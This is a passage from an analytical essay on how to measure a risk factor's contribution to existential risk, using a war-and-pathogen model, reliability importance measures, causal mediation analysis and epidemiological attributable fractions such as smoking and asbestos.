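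The remaining route, new weapons, has the largest effect on the result. Clare estimated it twice, once for a century with a great-power war and once for a century without one.

| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents transformative weapons | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Someone deploys them | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

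The left-hand column is essential because it shows the risk that would remain without a war. If we take 50% for the first step and the midpoints of the other ranges, the probability of catastrophe is about 3.2% with a war and 0.7% without one. Multiplying 3.2% by the 35% chance of war gives 1.1 percentage points of risk from wartime catastrophes. The removal effect is smaller, at 35% of the difference between the columns, or 0.9 percentage points. Midpoints are a crude replacement for Clare's full ranges, but with any numbers we would estimate the risk with and without a war, subtract, and then multiply the difference by the probability of war.

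Clare's total was between 1% and 2%, with more than 99% of it coming from new weapons. According to a footnote, this agrees well with Ord's figure of a tenth of one in six. I think the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Clare knew Ord's figure and both relied heavily on intuition. The two estimates also emphasise different mechanisms. Much of Ord's effect comes from better cooperation and smaller arsenals, which would help even if no war was going to break out. Clare discusses this route but leaves it out of the model because its effect is very uncertain and could go in either direction. Tension might block treaties and speed up dangerous research, but it might also lead states to build better defences, or to adopt such different policies that they don't all make the same mistake. If tension is as harmful as Ord suspects, Clare's total would have to rise and would no longer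 match Ord's.

Several academics whom Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it had no feedback loops, although a new weapon can make war more or less likely. It also omitted smaller states, which might build such weapons on their own or start a regional conflict that draws in the larger powers. Clare accepted that these gaps were real and expected more research to change some of the probabilities by a factor of ten. The model still helps show where people disagree. A critic who thinks war adds very little risk can say whether new weapons are unlikely to appear, to be used, or to end the world if used.

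### Climate change and its indirect effects

Climate change is the usual example of a hazard that might do most of its damage through other hazards. In the discussion under their own LessWrong post, Harth asks readers to suppose that a perfect solution to climate change would lower existential risk by ten percentage points. One point comes from scenarios in which heat brings society to a halt. The other nine come from scenarios in which climate change worsens international tensions and leads to a nuclear war, and the nuclear winter kills everyone. Harth thinks climate change clearly contributes all ten points.

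A reader asked why the two figures should be added, since policies that address the heat, such as cutting emissions, hardly overlap with those that address nuclear winter, such as disarmament or clearing soot from the atmosphere. Harth replied that the nine points were only part of the risk of nuclear winter. The whole risk might be 25%, and solving climate change would lower it to 16% while also lowering the direct risk from 1% to zero. The reader then agreed that both reductions should be counted together, because the same policy would achieve both. Disarmament could also achieve the nine-point reduction, and if nuclear war were already impossible, solving climate change would lower the total risk by only one point.

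Harth chose these numbers to make the principle clear. Ord's estimates have a less extreme ratio. Ord's table puts the direct risk from climate change at 0.1%, and in the interview Ord estimates its contribution as a risk factor at between 0.1% and 1%. In Ord's view, climate change would make this contribution by constantly straining governments and international institutions, using up attention and goodwill that they need for other problems.

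Ord is more sceptical of stories in which climate change and some second disaster strike together, because two independent events with a probability of 1 in 100 each coincide only once in 10,000 times. The size of the other risk is important here. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and that it would make an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. With Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, the added risk is

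0.05 × 9 × 0.0001 = 0.000045

or less than a two-hundredth of a percentage point. Compare a mild and nearly certain effect on the largest risks. If the strain of climate change has raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth each, they would be about 12.1% without it instead of the 13.3% in Ord's table. The difference is 1.2 points, which is slightly above the top of Ord's range and more than 250 times the effect of the tenfold increase.

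There is little evidence on any of this. *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Beard, Holt and colleagues, 2021) found that existing climate models concentrate on direct effects, although the greatest risks may be indirect. The assessments it reviewed trace effects in one direction, from emissions to warming to damage, and don't adequately account for how people react. Societies might cooperate and cut emissions faster, or they might seize land and resources from each other. A total effect has to include both kinds of reaction, because it covers everything that changes downstream of an intervention. But the paper also concluded that nobody had yet described a clear and credible way for climate change to cause a global catastrophe. That gives little support to a figure as large as Harth's nine points, though it doesn't show that the indirect contribution is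 negligible.

### Adding across hazards

When a factor works through several hazards, it is tempting to add up the risk from each. The exchange on x-risks and risk factors offers a formula for this under the name of the law of total probability:

Pr(Y) = Pr(Y | X₁) + Pr(Y | X₂) + …

A similar calculation elsewhere on the forum finds the chance of extinction in a great-power war by adding the chance of extinction given war and an engineered pandemic to the chance given war and transformative AI, and so on. Both versions leave out the probabilities of the cases. The correct law, for cases that can't coincide and that cover every possibility, is

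Pr(Y) = Pr(Y | X₁) × Pr(X₁) + Pr(Y | X₂) × Pr(X₂) + …

In the war-and-pathogen model, the faulty formula adds the 50% probability of catastrophe in a war with a release to the 5% probability in a war without one, which gives 55% instead of the correct 9.5%. The formula can give a probability above 100%, because each new deadly but improbable hazard adds its full conditional risk to the sum.

The cases must also not overlap, so a century with both an engineered pandemic and a dangerous AI needs its own case. To calculate the effect of preventing a war, we must take the formula's weights from the probability of each hazard in a world where someone has prevented it. In the variant with tension, the probability of a release in that world is 3.6%, compared with only 2% in periods that happen to be peaceful.

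### Choosing a change to measure

Almost nobody can abolish war, and someone who can only make it a little less likely may care more about the effect of a small change than the effect of removing it. Others need to know how high the risk would be if a protection failed. Reliability engineers have a separate number, called an importance measure, for each of these effects. The measures were developed for machines with components that fail, but they apply to any risk model if we treat the presence of a factor as the failure of a component.

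Let R be the present risk, R⁺ the risk if the factor were certain to occur, and R⁻ the risk if it could not occur.

| Measure | Definition | War | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | R⁺ − R⁻ | 0.093 | 0.17 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | (R − R⁻) / R | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Risk achievement worth | R⁺ / R | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| Risk reduction worth | R / R⁻ | 10.3 | 2.1 |

Birnbaum importance, which the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the change in total risk when a factor goes from absent to present. It is also the slope of total risk against the factor's probability, so it gives the value of a small improvement. The Fussell-Vesely measure was originally the share of risk from combinations of failures that include the component. When failures are rare, this share is close to the removal effect divided by the total risk, which is how analysts often calculate it. Risk reduction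 worth expresses that fraction in another form, so it always gives the same ranking. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the component were certain to fail.

Nuclear power stations use these measures routinely. A station's risk model traces how failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators could combine to damage the reactor core. A 2004 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule lets stations relax some special requirements on equipment that matters little for safety. Under industry guidance that the commission accepts, stations provisionally class a component as important to safety if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth is above 2. A panel of people who know the station then reviews the results and considers what the model may have missed.

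The guidance uses two measures because either one alone can miss something important. Suppose a pressure vessel has a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in a year, and its failure would certainly damage the core. If the total risk of core damage is 1 in 100,000 a year, making the vessel perfect would remove only a thousandth of that risk. The vessel's Fussell-Vesely importance is therefore 0.001, well below the threshold. But its risk achievement worth is 100,000, because the risk would rise by that factor if the vessel were certain to fail, so neglecting it could be very dangerous. An unreliable pump with a good backup can account for a noticeable share of the present risk, even though the risk would rise only modestly if the pump were certain to fail.

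Each of these measures is calculated by changing one component and leaving the rest of the plant as it is, so a group of components can matter a great deal even if each one looks unimportant. If either of two pumps is enough to cool the core, removing one may barely change the risk, while removing both would be disastrous. Operators who want to relax requirements on many components therefore also have to test what happens if all of them become less reliable together.

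Ratios also depend on the rest of the risk. A component that contributes 1 in a million a year has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.01 in a plant with a total annual risk of 1 in 10,000, and 0.1 in a plant with a total of 1 in 100,000. It looks ten times as important in the safer plant, though it is equally dangerous in both. Comparisons within one plant avoid this problem, but they still include only the failures in the model. That limit is more serious for existential risk, because engineers have records of how often pumps fail and nobody has comparable records for the end of civilisation.

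Dependence between factors causes a subtler error. When components fail independently, a component's removal effect equals its probability of failure multiplied by its Birnbaum importance. This holds for war, where 0.20 × 0.093 gives 1.86 percentage points. For a release, the same calculation gives 0.036 × 0.17, or 0.61 points, far below the true effect of 1.06. The result is too low because the calculation assumes releases are equally likely in peace and war, while in the model they are concentrated in wartime, when each one does the most harm.

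### Two rankings for two decisions

Removing war lowers the total risk by 1.86 percentage points, while removing the pathogen release lowers it by 1.06. But the release has the higher Birnbaum importance, which is the difference in total risk between when a cause occurs and when it doesn't (0.17, against 0.093 for war). Both rankings are correct, because a release adds more risk than a war if it occurs, but a war is much more likely. Which ranking to use for a decision depends on what changes someone could actually make.

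| Change | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|
| Halve the probability of war, from 20% to 10% | 0.93 points |
| Halve the probability of a release, in both war and peace | 0.53 points |
| Cut the probability of war by one point, from 20% to 19% | 0.093 points |
| Cut the probability of a release by one point, in both war and peace | 0.17 points |

Cutting the probability of war by a given proportion lowers the risk more than cutting the probability of the pathogen by the same proportion, but the order reverses if both are cut by the same number of percentage points. A government that wants to know how much of its risk depends on keeping the peace should look at the removal effect of war, which is also the most that any programme could reduce the risk by making war less likely. Someone comparing two specific proposals should estimate how many percentage points each would take off the probability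 of its factor, then multiply that by the factor's Birnbaum importance. Risk achievement worth suits a regulator deciding which protections must never lapse, and the pathogen ranks first on that measure too.

Ord's advice on dividing money between risks relies on the removal effect. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes the book as treating a risk's importance as the amount it contributes to the total risk. It also quotes a "Principle of Proportionality", under which equally tractable risks should receive resources in proportion to their contributions. The critique objects that the book gives no justification for this principle and makes hardly any attempt to estimate tractability. For example, biological risks are fairly well understood, and many of the remaining problems are in engineering and regulation, while it is much less clear how to align an advanced AI system.

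The principle can be derived only from a particular meaning of "equally tractable". If a 1% increase in spending always removes the same small fraction of a risk, whichever risk it is and however much people already spend on it, and if the total risk is the sum of the individual risks, then the best budget is proportional to the contributions. Proportional cuts are then the right unit, and the removal effect is the right measure. If a given sum instead reduces either factor by the same number of percentage points, a proportional budget in the model would spend most of the money on reducing the risk of war, although every pound would do more good against the pathogen.

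In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord worries that the idea of risk factors could draw people who care about existential risk into generic work on things everyone already considers important, such as education. A factor can contribute a lot to the risk and still be a poor choice for one more person to work on, because so much else influences it that their own effect would be tiny. In the model, a peace project has to lower the probability of war by about 1.8 percentage points to do as much good as a biosecurity project that lowers the probability of a release by one percentage point.

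## Separating direct from indirect effects

A researcher who compares periods with and without a war while holding the chance of a pathogen release fixed will miss war's indirect effect. In the war-and-pathogen model, a war raises the probability of catastrophe by 9.3 percentage points. If releases stay at their peacetime rate of 2%, the same war raises it by only

0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.057

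or 5.7 points. The other 3.6 points come from releases that happen because of the war. Since the probability of war is 20%, the mistake lowers war's removal effect from 1.86 points to 1.14, barely above the pathogen's 1.06. If the researcher looks only at periods without a release, war's figure drops to 1.00 and the pathogen takes first place.

Adjusting for confounders, which are common causes of the exposure and the outcome, removes a distortion, but adjusting for a mediator removes a real effect, a mistake epidemiologists call over-adjustment. *Consideration of overadjustment bias in guidelines and tools for systematic reviews* describes it as common practice. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which about seven in ten studies of several risk factors adjusted every factor for all the others, which removes any part of a factor's effect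 that acts through another factor. Later reviewers are poorly placed to catch the problem. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* covered 84 systematic reviews of health inequalities and found that only four clearly defined both their confounders and their mediators, and only two drew causal diagrams.

Smit and colleagues show that over-adjustment can make an effect look too large or reverse its direction, as well as make it look too small, which is what many epidemiologists expect and what happens for war in the model. In their simulated data, women with more education have a risk of breast cancer 2 percentage points higher than other women. After adjustment for smoking, the difference is 13 points. Education makes these women less likely to smoke, which lowers their risk, and adjusting for smoking removes that protection but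 keeps the ways education raises the risk. Adjustment could also overstate the effect of war. If governments responded to a war by closing every laboratory that held a dangerous pathogen, so that releases stopped, the total effect of war would be 4.8 points, but holding releases at their peacetime rate would give 5.7.

Whether to adjust for releases depends on the causal graph. In the variant of the model where international tension causes both wars and releases, war has no effect on releases, so comparing periods that match on releases correctly estimates war's total effect. That effect is about 6.3 points, whereas the raw difference between periods with and without a war is 9.3. The same adjustment also gives 6.3 in the original model, where the correct total effect is 9.3.

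### Controlled and natural effects

Sometimes people do want to know a direct effect, which then needs a definition. Y(a, m) is the outcome when someone sets the exposure to a and the mediator to m, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. M(a) is the value the mediator takes when the exposure is a, if no one sets the mediator. Each effect below is an average over all periods.

| Effect | Definition | For war, in percentage points |
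|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, no release | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 5.0 |
| Controlled direct effect, with a release | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 40.0 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 5.7 |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.8 |

A controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one value for every case, so war has a separate controlled direct effect for each value of the release. The natural direct effect instead gives each period the release, or lack of one, that it would have had in peacetime. Robins and Greenland (1992) developed this approach in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, calling it the "pure direct effect". *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates it with the part of the fall in heart attack risk from giving up smoking that has nothing to do with blood pressure. The name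 "natural" comes from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001.

Pearl explains the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. If a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin, the drug's natural direct effect on that patient is zero, because the patient would not take aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect with aspirin is positive. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin alongside the drug needs the controlled direct effects. A manufacturer that hopes to remove the headaches needs the natural direct effect to know whether the drug would still work if patients took aspirin only for their other headaches.

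There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding the release fixed blocks the path that runs through it, but no variable in the model can be held fixed to block the direct path from war to catastrophe. The natural indirect effect avoids this problem by keeping each period at peace while setting its release to what it would have been in a war.

The natural direct and indirect effects in the table add up to 6.5 points, 2.8 short of the total, because the indirect effect measures extra releases in peacetime, when a release is much less deadly. During a war, the same extra releases add 3.6 points instead of 0.8, and 5.7 + 3.6 gives the full 9.3. Alternatively, we can keep the indirect effect at 0.8 and measure the direct effect with releases at their wartime rate. The direct effect is then 8.5 points, and the sum is again 9.3. War's effect is therefore 61% direct by one accepted definition and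 91% direct by another.

### The four-way decomposition

In 2014 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele published a decomposition that splits the total effect into four parts and keeps the disputed 2.8 points separate. Let p₁₁ be the probability of catastrophe with both a war and a release, p₁₀ the probability with only a war, p₀₁ with only a release, and p₀₀ with neither. The interaction, p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, is 0.35.

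| Part | Calculation | Points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mediation nor interaction | p₁₀ − p₀₀ = 0.05 | 5.0 | 54% |
| Interaction alone | 0.35 × 0.02 | 0.7 | 8% |
| Mediation and interaction together | 0.35 × (0.10 − 0.02) | 2.8 | 30% |
| Mediation alone | (p₀₁ − p₀₀) × (0.10 − 0.02) | 0.8 | 9% |
| **Total effect** | | **9.3** | **100%** |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. A war adds 5.0 points by causing famine and other damage that doesn't require a pathogen, and 0.7 points by making releases that would have happened anyway deadlier. It also causes extra releases. These would add 0.8 points even if they were no deadlier than peacetime releases, and their added deadliness contributes another 2.8.

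Combining the parts gives a simpler split, in which mediation accounts for 3.6 points and interaction for 3.5. These figures overlap by 2.8 points, the part of the effect that requires both. VanderWeele argues for counting the overlap as mediated when the question is about mediation, because it would not exist if war had no effect on releases. Dividing the credit between war and the pathogen is a separate problem that requires a rule for sharing joint effects. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, object that researchers often treat the overlap as a statistical nuisance although it can carry clinically important information. In the model, the overlap makes up almost a third of war's effect.

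VanderWeele applied the decomposition to a genetic variant linked to lung cancer. People with the variant tend to smoke more, and researchers had debated whether this explained their higher risk. The data covered 1,836 patients and 1,452 people without the disease. Carrying two copies of the variant instead of none raised the risk by 77%. Only 6% of this increase came from heavier smoking, with or without interaction, while 55% came from interaction alone. The variant therefore seems to matter mainly by making cigarettes more harmful to its carriers. The estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval for interaction alone of 8% to 101%. The number of cigarettes smoked a day also doesn't capture how deeply people inhale.

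### Comparing worlds that cannot both occur

We know every probability in the invented model, but a researcher with real data has to assume that no unmeasured factor confounds the relationship between war and catastrophe, between release and catastrophe, or between war and release. These are strong assumptions about history, but an experimenter could satisfy them in a laboratory by randomising both the exposure and the mediator.

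The natural effects need a further assumption that no experiment can guarantee, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out. The assumption is that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′), where a and a′ are different settings of the exposure. For war, this means that whether a period would have had a release in peacetime carries no information about how deadly a war would have been in that period. Statisticians call this cross-world independence because it relates what happens in a world at war to what happens in one at peace, and each period gets only one of the two.

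*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes a medical case in which only this assumption fails. A researcher wants to know how much of the benefit of knee replacement comes from faster walking. Unknown to the researcher, some patients have a gene that damages their knees and also makes surgical wounds scar badly. Surgery removes the gene's influence on walking, and people who never have surgery have no surgical scars. So the gene doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life within either group. But patients who would have walked slowly without surgery are more likely to carry the gene, and so to scar badly after surgery. The standard formula combines the walking speeds of one group with the outcomes of the other and doesn't account for this connection.

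Similarly, careless supervision of civilian laboratories might cause most peacetime leaks, and the same carelessness might leave a country badly prepared for a war's destruction, even if wartime releases come from armies rather than civilian laboratories. War would then do the most damage in the periods that would have had a leak in peacetime, and the natural direct effect would be larger than 5.7 points.

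Without the assumption, the model's probabilities give only a range for the natural direct effect. The maximum occurs if war plus a release would be fatal in every period with a peacetime release (2% of periods), and the 5% of periods in which war alone would be fatal all fall outside that group. Subtracting the 0.2% peacetime risk gives 5 + 2 − 0.2 = 6.8 points. The minimum occurs if, in every period with a peacetime release, war alone would be fatal but war plus a release would not, which gives 5 − 2 − 0.2 = 2.8 points. This case is odd because it requires a release to prevent a war from being fatal, and ruling it out would narrow the range. The controlled direct effect is still exactly 5.0 points, because it compares worlds with the same release status and doesn't need the assumption.

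Andrews and Didelez also simulated more than 300,000 versions of the knee example to see how much the assumption matters. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the error in the direct effect never exceeded about four percentage points within the range they thought plausible. But in one of the worst cases, the error was almost 70% of the true effect, and the bounds ran from −42 to +57 points.

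Robins and Greenland had already shown that when an exposure and a mediator interact, a trial can't separate direct from indirect effects, even if it randomises both the exposure and an intervention that blocks the mediator's effects. Such a trial can estimate how much of the harm from the exposure could be prevented by controlling the mediator, which is often what a decision requires. For war in the model, that is 9.3 − 5.0 = 4.3 points, or 46%, which covers mediation, interaction and both together.

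### Paths that share a step

Adding factors to the graph makes direct and indirect effects harder to separate. Suppose that war causes famine, and that famine both kills people directly and drives desperate groups to release a pathogen. To isolate war's entire effect through the pathogen, we must include the path war → famine → release → catastrophe and exclude war → famine → catastrophe. Famine must therefore take its wartime value where it affects the release and its peacetime value where it affects survival, at the same time.

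The calculation depends on how often the same period would have a famine in war but not in peace, or the reverse, and even unlimited data can't determine that. If 30% of wars bring a famine and 10% of peaceful periods have one, the share of periods that would have a famine either way could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Computer scientists call a variable like famine a "recanting witness" because the calculation gives it one value along one causal path and a different value along another, like a witness who changes their story. According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that in most settings the natural effects can't be identified when such a variable is present. Measuring famine perfectly doesn't help. The problem doesn't depend on hidden confounding either, since Pearl gives a path-specific effect that can't be identified even when all the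 background causes are independent.

Some extra assumptions make the calculation possible. One is that all the relationships are linear, and another is that war's direct effect in each period is the same with or without a release. The second is false in the war-and-pathogen model, where war adds 5 points without a release and 40 with one. The total effect of war needs neither assumption, because calculating it means letting famine take a single value and tracing all the consequences.

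### Drawing the mediator at random

Researchers usually avoid these difficulties by using interventional effects. These are defined by drawing at random whether each wartime period has a release, with the peacetime probability of 2%, rather than by using whether that period would have had one in peacetime. An experimenter could do this in principle, for example by drawing lots. In the model, the direct effect is again 5.7 points and the indirect effect 3.6. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that dropping the cross-world assumption changes the definitions but not the formulas.

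A forerunner of the idea appears in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), which defines "standardized" direct effects by drawing the mediator from any chosen distribution, with the natural direct effect as a special case. The paper also argues that a natural effect has empirical meaning only if someone can explain how to carry out the intervention.

Drawing the mediator at random breaks the link between a particular period and its own mediator. The result describes the average effect of a policy that changes the release rate, not how much of war's actual harm came through each path. The direct and indirect effects may also fail to add up to the total. Suppose half of all wars cause a famine, a fifth of famines lead to a release, and the world ends only if famine and release coincide. None of this happens in peacetime, so war's total effect is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percentage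 points. If we draw the release at random with its overall wartime probability of 10%, half the releases occur in wars without a famine and do no harm. The interventional effects then add up to 5 points instead of 10.

Another option, which Andrews and Didelez describe, is to split the exposure into components that somebody could change separately. For example, a treaty could keep biological weapons out of wars without making wars less destructive in other ways. Defining these "separable" effects doesn't require comparing two worlds, but it does require one component of war that acts only through releases and another that never does.

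### Risks that act through other risks

Besides assigning deaths to diseases, the Global Burden of Disease project estimates how much of each disease would disappear without each of dozens of risk factors. Mediation is common because many of these factors act through each other. For instance, excess weight raises blood pressure, and both contribute to heart disease.

The project reports the whole effect of excess weight, including the part that runs through blood pressure. It corrects for indirect effects only when it estimates the joint effect of several risks. It multiplies each risk's attributable fraction by the proportion of its effect that does not pass through the other risks in the group, then combines the fractions as if the risks were independent.

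Here is the method with invented figures. Excess weight accounts for 20% of heart disease, high blood pressure accounts for 50%, and 30% of the effect of excess weight passes through blood pressure. The corrected fraction for weight is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, and the joint fraction is

1 − (1 − 0.14) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.57

or 57%. Without the correction it would be 60%, and simply adding the two fractions would give 70%.

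The correction is reasonable when the risks multiply each other and some disease would remain without them. It works badly for the war-and-pathogen model. War has an attributable fraction of 90%, 39% of which is mediated by a release, and a release has an attributable fraction of 51%. The method gives a joint fraction of about 78%, although removing both factors would remove all of the risk. Without a release, war causes every remaining catastrophe, so its unmediated effect accounts for 100% of the remaining risk, not the 55% that the method uses.

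### Testing whether the paths interact

If the direct and indirect paths didn't interact, most of these competing definitions would agree and the decomposition would be much simpler. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, proposes a statistical test for this interaction, which estimates how much the direct effect changes when the mediator moves from its unexposed to its exposed behaviour. For war, the change is 8.5 − 5.7 = 2.8 points, the same as the part that needs both mediation and interaction. If the estimate is not significantly different from zero, the analyst drops the interaction term from the decomposition.

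By this definition, two paths can interact only if both exist. Asbestos has no indirect path through smoking, so the test would detect no interaction, however strongly asbestos and smoking interact as causes.

Plečko applies similar tests to the raw association between two factors, which may include confounding as well as cause and effect. In the earlier variant, where tension causes both wars and releases, periods with a war are still 9.3 points riskier than periods without one, and the difference still splits into 5.7, 0.8 and 2.8. But the 0.8 is now confounding, and the 2.8 is interaction between confounding and the effect of war.

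A significant result is good evidence of interaction if the graph is right. A nonsignificant result is much weaker evidence that there is no interaction, because the sample may be too small or interactions in opposite directions may cancel out. There are no existential catastrophes to sample, so researchers could at most test for interaction in smaller disasters and then argue that the pattern would hold in larger ones. For example, they could test whether epidemics kill a larger proportion of the people they infect in wartime.

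### When the path matters

Harth's argument that existential risk is a single category implies that the order of steps on a path doesn't matter for decisions. This is right for a fixed intervention. A reliable way to prevent war would lower the model's total risk by 1.86 points, regardless of how much of that reduction is direct or indirect.

People who can't prevent war can still intervene at several other points, but they can't tell from the total effect of war how much each intervention would achieve.

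| Change, with war as likely as before | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|
| Prevent every wartime release | 0.90 points |
| Keep wartime releases down to the peacetime rate | 0.72 points |
| Treat victims well enough that war and release merely add | 0.70 points |

The second row is 0.20 × 3.6, the probability of war multiplied by the mediated part of its effect, and the third is 0.20 × 3.5, the same probability multiplied by the part due to interaction. These two parts can't be added together, because they overlap in the 2.8 points that need both mediation and interaction. Each project has its own total effect, so Harth's principle applies again once somebody has specified the project. The paths are useful earlier, for working out what an untried project would do.

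Separating direct from indirect effects also helps when applying a result to new conditions. Pearl uses an old example of a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy causes clots too, so the pill also prevents some clots by preventing pregnancies. Its total effect depends on how many women would otherwise become pregnant, which varies between societies, but its direct effect on the blood depends on biology and should be much the same everywhere.

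Similarly, suppose new technology doubles the probability of a release in both war and peace. The total effect of war rises from 9.3 to 13.6 points. Its controlled direct effect without a release stays at 5.0, but its natural direct effect rises from 5.7 to 6.4, because the war now coincides with more of the releases that would happen anyway. The controlled effect is therefore safer to carry over, together with a new estimate of how often releases happen. A historian who measured the effect of war in a century when nobody could make such a pathogen would have found a total effect of 5.0 points, which would leave out almost two-thirds of the 13.6 points war adds now.

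## Why separate contributions add up to more than the whole

In the war-and-pathogen model, removing war would lower the total risk of 2.06% by 1.86 percentage points, and removing the pathogen release would lower it by 1.06 points. These effects add up to 2.92 points, or 142% of the total risk. Each effect is correct, but their sum counts some catastrophes twice. In 100,000 periods, the model produces 2,060 catastrophes on average. Removing war would avert 1,860 of them and removing releases would avert 1,060, so at least 860 appear in both counts because preventing either the war or the release would have been enough to avert them.

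### Smoking and asbestos

Lung cancer, a real disease, gives a similar result. Hilt and colleagues reported rates of 0.12% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If the exposures explain all the differences between these rates, we can work out what would happen to 10,000 people who have both.

| Change | Lung cancers | Cancers prevented | Proportion prevented |
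|---|---|---|---|
| None | 451 | | |
| Remove smoking | 67 | 384 | 85% |
| Remove asbestos | 95 | 356 | 79% |
| Remove both | 12 | 439 | 97% |

The separate figures for smoking and asbestos add up to 164%, although removing both would prevent only 97% of the cancers. Removing each cause separately would prevent 384 and 356 cases, which add up to 740, or 301 more than the 439 prevented by removing both. Those 301 cases are the interaction of 3.01 percentage points, and both separate figures include all of them.

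Epidemiologists often test for interaction by multiplying risks instead of adding them, which can hide this overlap. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, point out that the same lung cancer data show a negative interaction on the multiplicative scale. Asbestos makes lung cancer about six times as likely in non-smokers but less than five times as likely in smokers. But smokers start from a much higher risk, so removing asbestos from the homes of 10,000 smokers prevents over six times as many cancers as removing it from the homes of 10,000 non-smokers. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that asbestos should be removed from smokers' homes first, although a planner who went by the risk ratios would start with non-smokers' homes.

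The overlap remains even when the effects multiply exactly. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Each year there is 1 case per 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. Smoking multiplies the rate by four whether or not people drink, so a multiplicative test would show no interaction. Yet among people who do both, 9 of the 12 cases would disappear without smoking and 8 would disappear without alcohol. These fractions, 75% and 67%, happen to add up to 142% again.

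### The population attributable fraction

All these percentages describe people with both exposures. The population attributable fraction is the removal effect divided by the total risk in a whole population, including people with neither exposure.

Suppose that half of a population smokes, a tenth has worked with asbestos, and smoking is equally common among asbestos workers and everyone else. With the rates above, 0.74% of the population would develop lung cancer, compared with 0.175% without smoking and 0.535% without asbestos. The population attributable fractions are therefore 76% for smoking and 28% for asbestos. The asbestos fraction is far lower than the 79% among people with both exposures because 90% of the population never worked with asbestos. The two fractions add up to 104%, but removing both exposures would prevent 84% of the cancers.

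A factor's contribution can also change even when the factor itself does not. If an anti-smoking campaign cut the proportion of smokers in this population from 50% to 10%, removing asbestos would prevent 85 cancers per 100,000 people instead of 206. Rothman and Greenland make the general point that the strength of a cause depends on how common the causes it interacts with are.

A large fraction may also just reflect a broadly defined cause. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* points out that being over 15 has an attributable fraction of practically 100% for breast cancer, but this doesn't help anyone prevent the disease. Similarly, "human activity" accounts for more than 99% of the risk in Ord's table, where natural hazards contribute only 2 in 10,000 to a total risk of 1 in 6.

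Even a narrower factor needs a specified intervention. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* gives the example of obesity, which a country might reduce through diet and exercise or, in theory, through mass liposuction. The two programmes would affect mortality differently, and neither effect would necessarily match the published fraction. That fraction assumes that obese people's risk immediately drops to everyone else's while nothing else changes.

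### Component causes

In 1976, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model that explains why the fractions overlap. In this model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together make a disease inevitable but would not produce it if any one of them were missing. Each condition in the set is a component cause. Smoking is a component cause of many lung cancers, but it is not sufficient by itself, since many smokers never get the disease.

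Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose old head injury has damaged their balance. Years later, the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury, the ice, the wind, the shoes and the lack of a handrail may all be components of the same sufficient cause. A handrail could have prevented the fracture even if nobody had known about the head injury. The components don't have to act at the same time, and here decades might separate them.

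If every case of a disease needed the same five components, and any of them could be removed, removing any one would prevent every case. Each component would therefore have an attributable fraction of 100%, and the five fractions would add up to 500%. A more detailed description of the mechanism could add more components, so the sum has no upper limit.

Scientists have made mistakes by assuming that the contributions of separate causes can't add up to more than 100%. In the 1970s, an unpublished paper from the US National Institutes of Health proposed that up to 40% of cancer was attributable to people's work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cancer, which left much less than 40% for work. Rothman and Greenland call this reply a fallacy because the same cancer can be attributable to both smoking and a chemical at work. The 40% may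 still have been too high, but subtracting the other causes from 100% couldn't show that. Subtracting the nine rows of Ord's table from the total would likewise leave nothing for great-power war, since the rows already add up to slightly more than the total.

Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) illustrates how causes overlap with five imaginary people who died after exposure to some mix of hepatitis C, smoking and alcohol. Removing hepatitis C would have saved three of them, and so would removing smoking, but removing both would have saved only four. The article adds that if 50% of deaths are attributed to one risk factor and 30% to another, more than 20% of the deaths could remain after removing both, because the two factors may overlap.

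### Backup causes

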